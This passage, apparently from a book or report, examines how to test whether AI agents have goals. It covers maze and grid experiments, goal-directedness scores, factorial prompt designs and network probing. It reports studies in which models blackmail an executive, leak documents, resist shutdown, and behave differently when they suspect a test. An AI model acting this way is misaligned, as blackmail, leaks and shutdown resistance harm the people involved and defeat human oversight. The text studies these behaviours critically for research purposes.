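Arghal, Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the useless key in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on a harder version of their grid, where fog hid each square until the agent came within three squares of it with no wall in between. The model doubled back for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. These mistakes do not show that it had no goal. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also doubled back and returned to known dead ends, and without the fog GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids. In the fog, both models reasoned about their next step but almost never about earlier ones, and Arghal and colleagues suspected that the models' training had included few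 problems of this sort.

The opposite mistake is to credit a system with a goal because it does well. GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal move every time in the grids without inner walls. A system that followed only the rule "get closer to the goal's row or column" would have done the same, because every such step in an open grid lies on a shortest path.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that, outside the laboratory, pursuing the wrong goal may itself make a system incompetent, so poor performance can be a result of the goal as well as a reason to doubt that the system has it.

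### Scoring an agent against its own skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how far a model uses the skills it has. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a task that divides into smaller ones, and run the agent on the whole task.
2. Test the agent on each smaller task separately and record its errors.
3. Simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size but otherwise does everything right. Its average result is the ceiling.
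4. Simulate an agent that acts at random. Its average result is the floor.
5. Work out where the real agent's average result lies between the floor and the ceiling.

As a formula, the agent's goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{A-F}{C-F}$$

Here A is the agent's average total reward, F is the floor, and C is the ceiling, the highest average that any policy with the same skills could reach. An agent that makes full use of its skills scores 1, even if those skills are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means that the testers underestimated the agent's skills.

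The tasks involve three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
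| Plan and execute | Build those towers while 20% of its actions turn into random ones and 20% of the updates contain a stray passage from Wikipedia | The same three, and building towers on request |
| Combined | The same, but measure the blocks first | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times for each number of blocks, and the floor and ceiling came from 10,000 simulations.

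### The same towers, two scores

Suppose three blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm high. The possible two-block towers measure 18, 17 and 15 cm, so an agent that picks blocks at random averages 16.67 cm. Assume every agent recognises the tallest block and only has to choose between the other two. Noise puts those two in the wrong order 17% of the time if the agent takes one reading of each, and 3% of the time if it averages four.

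Now take an agent that reads a block four times when estimating its height is the only task, but just once when it has a tower to build. Its ceiling is 0.97 × 18 + 0.03 × 17 = 17.97 cm, and its towers average 17.83 cm. Its score is therefore

$$\frac{17.83-16.67}{17.97-16.67}=0.89$$

A second agent takes one reading in both situations. Its towers also average 17.83 cm, but its ceiling is the same height, so it scores 1. The first agent's towers are just as good, but it scores lower because it has a skill that it doesn't use.

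The real models behaved like the first agent. All of them took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro read five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Taking fewer readings can be efficient, since a block that is clearly too short doesn't need an exact height. In another run, the same model reread only the two tallest of four blocks and built the best tower. Everitt and colleagues reply that this would justify the fewer readings if the models had still built the best available towers, but most of the time they didn't.

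Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that they may have been using their skills fully. Neither built perfect towers in the plan-and-execute task, but both executed plans as well there as when execution was tested separately. The GPT-4 models built requested towers almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the information-gathering task, but they remained far below the ceiling.

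These scores are weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts than they seem. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a model with a low score may be pursuing something else, such as the short answers and quick completion that developers often train for. A high score doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, because rules that cover the parts of a task may also cover the whole. Everitt and colleagues' second measure, the number of readings a model takes before it settles on a height, has the same weakness. Tests of human motivation measure persistence in much the same way, but the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command, which looks like persistence.

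### Skills that do not combine

The ceiling is right only if models can still use the separately measured skills when a task combines them. To check whether long conversations weaken these skills, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models mostly did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall. But this guidance also spared the models from deciding what to do next, which is part of combining skills.

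Mathematics problems offer a stricter test, because the tester can supply the intermediate answers, so that reluctance to work through the steps can't explain a failure. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had one model break 354 problems into steps and then tested six others. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step separately but failed the whole problem in every attempt, even when given the steps and their answers. After the team removed likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. The problem set was deliberately hard, since the team kept only problems where one particular model had solved the steps and failed the whole. They also counted a step as solved if one attempt in eight was right.

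Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have this problem too, though sometimes less often. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the share of combined questions that a model failed despite solving every part was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. *AgentCoMa* (2025), which mixes a commonsense step with an arithmetic one, found a gap of about 29 points that was as large for reasoning models as for others. Under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, all such failures would count as unused skill, so a low score can mean either that a model did not try hard enough or that it could not combine the parts.

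### Taking over half of the task

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, avoid part of this difficulty by keeping the agent in the full task but automating half of it. Ten copies of one language model hold different pieces of information and need pieces from each other to complete tasks. The copies lose nothing by sending a piece, and their instructions ask them to maximise the group's revenue. In one condition, the system automatically requests every missing piece, so the copies only have to send pieces and hand in finished tasks. In another, it automatically answers every request, so the copies only have to ask for pieces and hand in finished tasks. The paper reports scores as percentages of what a simple, perfectly cooperative program achieves.

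| Model | Does everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 can clearly request pieces and hand in tasks, since it nearly matched the program when others always answered. Its low overall result comes from not sending pieces. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every column, so its failure looks like inability. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but did much worse when the system made the requests. The automatic requests may have disrupted its play, in which case this column does not measure its willingness to send.

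Yadav and colleagues then paid a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece sent. This raised o3's output by 191%, to about half of the program's. A bonus also draws attention to sending, but spelling out the best procedure without one had raised o3's output by only 83%. The larger effect suggests that o3 responded to the payment itself, changing its behaviour when an outcome changed in value, as a goal-based system would.

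### A language model on a grid

In their main experiment, Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of the whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. They built ten random grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, from fully open grids to mazes with a single route, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They measured the share of moves that lay on a shortest path.

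| Grid size | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

An agent that aims for the goal but plans less reliably as the problem grows would show this decline. (Probes on the same agent suggest that some of its mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.) An agent following the rule "step toward the goal if the way is open" would also decline, because more walls mean more places where the shortest path first leads away from the goal. Sorting the moves by whether the shortest path leads toward the goal or away from it could separate the two explanations. The rule is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second, while a weak planner should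 make mistakes in both.

The team also reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (swapping rows and columns), and exchanged start and goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of them made a statistically significant difference to the agent's results. An agent that always runs right, like the one in CoinRun, would fail on reflected levels.

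But comparing average performance on random grids and their mirror images can miss a preferred direction, because the mirror image of a random grid is another random grid. An agent that is good at rightward routes and bad at leftward ones would do worse on about half of the reflected grids and better on the other half, so the average difference would be zero. A tester should therefore check whether the gap between a grid and its mirror image is larger than the gap between two batches of runs on the same grid. Even this test would not catch a rule that refers to the goal's position, because the rule's moves are reflected along with the grid.

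### A key that opens nothing

The agent had shown it could use keys by reaching the goal in all 100 runs that required one to open a door. The team then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

The second figure is based on few moves, because 97.2% of moves were optimal. If a run took ten moves, 100 runs would contain about 28 non-optimal moves, 21 of them toward the key. An agent that strayed at random would move closer to the key about half the time, or 14 times, so the excess over chance would be about seven moves, and several of those could belong to one detour. The 17% also lacks a baseline like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Such a baseline would show how often the agent crosses that square when there is no key on it.

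In the grid with two equally short paths, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it chose each path with equal probability, the chance of a rate at least that high in 100 runs would be less than 0.1%. But the agent may not choose evenly even without the key, and the study does not report how often it took the same path in the matched grid with no key. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

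On the heuristic account, the agent usually follows the route to the goal, but a learned habit of approaching keys sometimes diverts it, much as the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' study collected keys it could not use. The result with two paths fits a goal just as well, because taking an equally short path past a key adds no steps and the key might be useful. The detours in the grid without a door are stronger evidence for a habit, since they added steps when the agent had been told to save them. Even this evidence is limited, because the prompt included instructions for using keys and doors whether or not the grid had a door, so the agent may have been following an instruction that did not apply.

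### Controls for ability

Four controls would have prevented most of the confusions above, and a reader can look for them in any published claim about a system's goals.

- Check the skill on every test item, and check that the item has a solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles, including one in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions. As Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out, that puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs in a boat for three, yet the paper had counted such cases as failures. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It still failed at moving a stack of about eight disks between pegs, even a few moves at a time, so some of the reported limits were real. Apple's revised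 paper drops the larger river puzzles and keeps its conclusion, because its models mostly failed from three pairs on. Without this control, a claim gives a failure rate but not the share of items that the system could have solved.

- Compare versions of equal difficulty. A claim that lacks this control attributes a change in behaviour to the feature the experimenter moved, when the new version was also harder to see or to solve. The yellow line that often vanished from the shrunken maze images is an example. Equal averages are not enough if a bias can cancel out across the test set.

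- Change the incentive. If a small bonus or a plain reminder makes the failure disappear, the system had the skill. Testers should try both, because a bonus is also a reminder. A claim without this control typically moves from "the model did not" to "the model cannot", or to "the model does not want to", on the strength of a single instruction.

- Run enough trials to tell a rule from noise. A habit that appears in 17% of runs stays hidden in a sample of ten runs about 16% of the time. An agent with no preference between two paths takes a given one at least seven times out of ten about 17% of the time. Runs on the same grid also resemble each other, so ten runs on one grid are worth less than one run on each of ten. The sign of a missing control here is a striking transcript, or a percentage without the number of runs and the number of different test items behind it.

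## Ruling out cues in the prompt

The language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* headed for the goal square because the experimenters had written that goal into its prompt. A maze mouse receives only an image, so whatever it pursues must come from training. A language-model agent receives its whole situation as text. If it seems to have a lasting goal of its own, it may instead be following an instruction in the text, playing a character the text suggests in the way such stories usually go, or responding to signs that it is being tested.

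*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape research began with impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing Nim.

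Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same risk in prompts. A language model acts only when given text, so the experimenter has to write the conditions under which the behaviour appears. In many studies, the prompt sets one goal, reveals a conflicting one, and leaves a harmful act as the way to reach one of them. Whether the model is scheming or obeying depends on how it weighs the two goals, and few studies state a theory of how it does this.

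One suggested control presents the same kind of conflict in a scenario that has nothing to do with shutdown. For example, a model is told to recommend dessert A and also learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, contradictory instructions are enough to explain the wavering, without supposing that the model wants to survive.

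### Varying two cues at once

A factorial design tests every combination of several prompt features. Suppose a travel agent built on a language model sometimes moves travellers to a different hotel without asking, and someone claims that it has a goal of saving money. An experimenter writes four prompts, which either include or omit an instruction to keep costs down and make the alternative hotel either cheaper or the same price. The rates of unrequested switches below are invented.

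| Invented rates | Other hotel costs the same | Other hotel is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about costs | 2% | 4% |
| Instruction to keep costs down | 4% | 40% |

A main effect is the average change that one feature makes. Here the instruction raises the average rate from 3% to 22%, and so does the lower price. Each figure is misleading by itself. The first suggests that the instruction makes the agent switch hotels in general, and the second suggests that the agent likes cheap hotels in general. The interaction measures how much one effect depends on the other. A lower price adds 36 percentage points when the instruction is there and 2 points when it isn't, so the interaction is 34 points. With 100 runs per prompt, its standard error would be about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This agent takes prices into account to pursue a goal that comes from the prompt.

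If the agent instead switched 2% of the time to equally priced hotels and 30% of the time to cheaper ones, with or without the instruction, there would be a main effect of price and no interaction. The agent would be saving money without being asked, as we would expect if it had a standing goal to do so. If it switched 30% of the time whenever the instruction was present, even to hotels that saved nothing, the wording would be triggering the switches.

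Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. Suppose the rate of the behaviour is 10% with neither feature, 30% with either one alone and 62% with both. The interaction is 12 percentage points, but there is almost none on the odds scale, because each feature multiplies the odds by about 3.9 whether or not the other is present. The hotel example shows an interaction on both scales, because multiplying the odds predicts about 8% for the last prompt, far below its rate of 40%.

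Several additions make the design more reliable:

- The role becomes a third feature, which doubles the number of prompts to eight. The agent might be a hard-nosed negotiator in half of them and an ordinary assistant in the rest.
- Each prompt exists in several paraphrases. A difference between conditions means little unless it is larger than the spread between paraphrases of one condition.
- A neutral passage of similar length and prominence replaces whatever the experimenter removes. Otherwise the shorter prompt also differs in tone and in how much there is to think about.
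- The experimenter records how often the model remarks, in each condition, that it may be in a test.

### Goal conflict and threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments in which 16 models played an email agent at a fictional company. Anthropic varied whether the agent faced a goal conflict and whether it faced a threat of replacement. In the goal conflict conditions, the prompt gave the agent a goal, usually to serve American interests, and company emails showed management moving in another direction. In the threat conditions, the emails showed that a new model would replace the agent that day. In the conditions without a threat, they made clear that the agent would stay. The agent could blackmail an executive in one scenario and leak documents to a rival company in another. The rates for five of the models, from 100 runs per condition, were as follows.

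| Model | Blackmail, conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Blackmail, neither | Leak, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 4% |

The zeros show that the models did not blackmail merely because they had come across compromising information. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rarely resorted to blackmail when threatened without a goal conflict. Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 86% in that condition. Obedience to an assigned goal cannot explain this, because its prompt contained no goal and its replacement was described as having the same priorities. One possible explanation is a desire to survive. Anthropic found others in the models' written reasoning, including distrust of the executive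 and the belief that their own survival was good for the company, and suspects a combination.

The last column concerns a different act in a different story, so these figures cannot show how conflict and threat interact. The prompts without a goal conflict also contained no assigned goal, so GPT-4.1's fall from 80% to about zero could come from removing the goal or from removing the conflict.

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposed pairs, in the document-leaking scenario. The model leaked the documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 60% when its goal was to share benefits globally. If it had a standing preference between these two goals, the rates should have differed more. The lowest rate, 2%, came when its goal was to let ethical principles guide all decisions, which is itself a reason not to leak.

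Less obvious wording may matter too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi passes on an informal test suggesting that the apparent self-preservation depended on one line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. The line was in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the rest of the input. Without published rates, this is only a reason to test the line properly.

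A further problem is that Anthropic rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a tester adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no special influence on the model. The tester chose the wording because it worked in that exact form, so almost any change is likely to weaken it. It is unknown how much of Anthropic's contrast comes from this effect. The fall from 96% to zero is large, but deleting some other equally prominent passage would have been a useful comparison.

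### Clearer instructions about shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, a notice that their machine was about to shut down. Some models prevented the shutdown. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have been following their instruction to finish the problems. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tested whether uncertainty about which instruction took priority could explain the behaviour. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of a similar task. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that triggered the shutdown, so saving its answers first counted as a failure.

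| What the model was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The fourth version raises the stakes for a model that values its survival, without changing the order of priorities. Compliance did not drop. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate for that wording is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

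However, this test could miss a weak preference for survival, because a clear order that already produces full compliance may outweigh it. Adding the threat of replacement to the second version, where 16% of runs failed, would have been a more sensitive test. The team concedes that the results leave room for a mild preference, and concludes that this environment is too sensitive to ambiguous instructions to provide much evidence about one.

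Palisade tried clarifications ranging from a polite request to an order that took priority over all other instructions. Clearer wording reduced the resistance of OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, it worked less well than the team's own wording. Two versions of nearly the same order gave different results, so a tester who had used only one would have been too confident, whichever one they used.

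*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extends the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown all affected the results. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. The paper describes the models as acting to complete their task, an explanation that doesn't require a survival drive either.

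### Twelve features of the prompt

Järviniemi and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a much larger factorial study. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as not sending an email the user had asked for. They call this unsanctioned behaviour, because much of it is fairly harmless and may have innocent causes. They varied 12 features of the environments. Six are strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These include a stated goal, a goal conflict, a threat, and whether the act would work. The other six include the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

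With all their possible values, the 12 features allow more than 7 million combinations. The team therefore drew each value at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The analysis estimates the odds of unsanctioned behaviour as

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature's value. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as about the same change as going from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

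The strongest influences were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the analysis could explain, with a share between 30% and 70% for most models. The share had no clear trend with capability, and Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure how to interpret it.

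Whether the act would work made little difference. Like the hotel's price, it should matter to an agent that chooses acts for their consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent elements of the story, and add that goal conflicts often filled several paragraphs while the information about success was subtler. In one case, that information was a calendar entry for a meeting where an email's recipient could hear the news anyway. A model may have overlooked it, so a tester should also ask the model, in separate runs, whether the act would work.

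The formula also adds up the effect of each factor separately, with no term for combinations. It would represent an agent that cares about success only when it has a goal, like the one in the hotel example, as having two main effects. Because the team drew the values independently and published its transcripts, others could add a term for the combination of stated goal and success. That term would provide more direct evidence about the goal-based account than any single effect in the study.

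Even a large effect may have a harmless explanation. In one environment, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. A competing goal could explain this, though a conflict is also a sensible reason to check with the user.

The study also tested six ways of telling the model how to reason, including a sentence very similar to the one in the informal test of Anthropic's prompt. These instructions were not among the strongest influences, but the environments and most of the models differed, so the sentence may still have mattered in Anthropic's scenario.

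The first versions of the environments usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so this team also had to rewrite its prompts. It tried each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models to avoid the problem with Anthropic's comparison. This protects the comparison between features, but the rates of unsanctioned behaviour still come from environments designed to produce it.

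Elstner, part of a team that studied scheming in four more realistic settings, reports rates of scheming near zero under ordinary prompts, with a high of 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Adding passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rates sharply, but adding passages from the prompts of real agent products rarely did. If the models had a strong standing goal, it should have shown up under the ordinary prompts too, provided the settings gave them enough reason to act on it.

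### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic added an instruction to the blackmail scenario for the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and it took no position in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

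The model blackmailed less often when it took the scenario for fiction. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation that it was only playing along with a story, since in that case it should have blackmailed more often. But the experimenters did not randomly assign whether the model took the scenario for fiction. Whatever inclined it to behave well in a run may also have inclined it to call the run a test, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

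The notice itself had a large effect. Even if the model had chosen blackmail every time it took no position, the overall rate would have been 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without a notice. Raising the question seems to have changed the behaviour, possibly by making the model think about evaluations, whatever it then concluded.

The features an experimenter wants to study can also make a model suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts, threats, oversight and the chance of success all changed how often Claude 4.5 models remarked, unprompted, that they might be in a test, though none of these features more than about doubled the odds. Any effect of these features on behaviour could therefore come partly from suspicion. The DeepMind team found something similar in the shutdown task. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini 2.5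 Pro raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. With a warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, and the model raised this possibility in 89% of them.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked at newer models' remarks about possibly being evaluated, with 20 runs each. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro made such a remark in 12 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, and the models from other companies in at most two. The behaviour the scenario was designed to detect appeared in 7 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12 runs with such a remark and in 4 of the 8 without. That is too few runs to detect a moderate difference. A model may also notice signs of an evaluation without mentioning them, as Lynch and colleagues point out.

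In one experiment, models could tell transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations when asked. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show models recognize when they are being tested themselves, because a model may be able to classify text without applying that skill to its own situation. A better experiment would randomly vary the signs of a test, such as whether company names look realistic or artificial, while keeping the goal, incentive and role the same.

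Lynch and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on its original blackmail tests. A low rate of misbehaviour on those tests today is hard to interpret by itself, because training may have changed a model's general disposition or only its response to similar scenarios. Testing models on new paraphrases and new stories would help distinguish the two.

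### A standing goal or one the prompt switches on

Sensitivity to prompts is evidence against a standing goal, one that a system carries from one conversation to the next, but the system may still have goals that depend on context. The maze network that went for cheese mainly when the cheese was near may have had such a goal. A language model may likewise take on a goal from its instructions and work out how to reach it, and within that conversation it would meet the requirements of the goal-based account.

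How much this distinction matters for safety is disputed. One view is that if a model takes its goals from the prompt, developers can set limits there too, as the DeepMind team did. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that a model that only follows instructions is much less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. The other view is that because staying in operation helps with almost any task, a model could infer this afresh in each conversation and resist interruption in all of them without a standing goal of survival. On that view, instructions against specific acts will not be enough, because nobody can list every unwanted act in advance.

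| Pattern across prompts | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The act serves one particular outcome, and persists across paraphrases, roles and neutral prompts | A standing goal |
| The act serves whichever goal the prompt contains, even opposite ones, and stops when it would achieve nothing | A goal the prompt switches on |
| The act follows the wording of a goal or role even when it would achieve nothing | A learned response to the wording |
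| The model wavers just as often in a harmless story with the same structure | Conflicting instructions |
| The act depends on signs of a test while everything else stays the same | A response to evaluation |

The published results fall in different rows. Claude Opus 4 was ready to leak documents for opposite goals, which fits the second row, although that experiment did not vary whether the leak would help. The study by Järviniemi and colleagues found that success had a weak influence, which fits the third row. Claude Opus 4 also reacted to a threat when it had no assigned goal, but this leaves the first row open because the reaction may have depended on that particular story.

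None of these studies includes a model known to have a standing goal, so it is unclear how reliably such designs would detect one. An experimenter could train a model to favour a harmless outcome, such as booking trains over flights, then run the full set of prompts without mentioning trains in the instructions. If the design missed that preference, its failure to find a survival goal in another model would be weak evidence that the model had none.

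## Looking inside the network

A mouse that plans a path to the cheese and a mouse that follows rules for approaching yellow patches may take the same steps in every maze a tester builds. Their networks must still compute those steps differently, and researchers can examine the computation directly. As a network processes an input, each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. The weights stay fixed after training but the activations change with the input, so anything the network computes about a particular maze must be in the activations.

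It makes sense to proceed in this order:

1. Find where the network stores information about the candidate goal, such as the position of the cheese.
2. Change the stored information and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if this were the goal.
3. Look for computation about future steps, such as a route that the network works out before it moves.

Stopping before the third step leaves open whether the network has a goal or a heuristic. A network may store the cheese's position without using it, and a network that does use it may only be following the rule "step toward the stored position if the way is open". The third step is needed even for a very competent agent, because the theorems of Richens and colleagues don't show that such an agent plans.

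### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues took the first two steps with the maze network whose choices between cheese and corner they had predicted from distances. About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works as a rough map of the maze. The team looked at these maps and found 11 channels with high values around the cheese, wherever they put it.

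They tested these channels by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into its run on the first maze, and let that run continue. If the channels hold only the cheese's position, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were at that other position. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

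The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information, and a test in the paper's appendix adds to the evidence. The team averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
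| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese increased the disturbance only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of the disturbance for those channels occurred even when the cheese did not move. Averaging over all squares may hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and that they may have picked channels that affect behaviour more in general.

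They also edited the activations by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They could not send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, the team removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. Each square's score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route there, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the probabilities multiply, a mouse that had these probabilities at every step of a ten-step route would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time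 in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Both figures understate how often it would eventually get there, because they count a single wasted step as a failure. Putting real cheese on the squares worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

A reader of the team's first post about this network asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to get cheese. The channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. If so, the edit gives the mouse a false belief without changing its motivation.

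Another of the team's experiments supports the view that the network's cheese-related activations represent where the cheese is rather than a desire for it. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the activations, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting the vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the examples they show, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, although a stronger desire for cheese should have increased it. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. We would expect this if the vector encodes a location, but a desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

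The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to wherever the cheese is. On this view, any motivation must be made up of steps that are not themselves motivations, so a step that merely records a position can still be part of one. They added that the channels seem to start the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, which a record of a position would not do.

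The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts but saw a practical difference between editing beliefs and editing values. A simple mouse goes wherever it "believes" the cheese to be. A system that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, so editing its values might control what it does more reliably than editing its beliefs. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not scale to such systems.

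An experiment could separate the network's belief about where the cheese is from the value it places on cheese, for example by using a mouse trained to eat both cheese and nuts. Changing the belief should send the mouse to the wrong square. Lowering the value should make it choose the nut wherever the two foods are, even when the cheese is nearer, while the channels still show the cheese in its true place. Nobody has identified such a value in the maze network.

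Either way, the cheese channels do not show whether the mouse has a goal. A mouse that follows rules for approaching cheese needs information about where the cheese is, just as a planner does, and the edit would give both the wrong location.

### Channels that push in one direction

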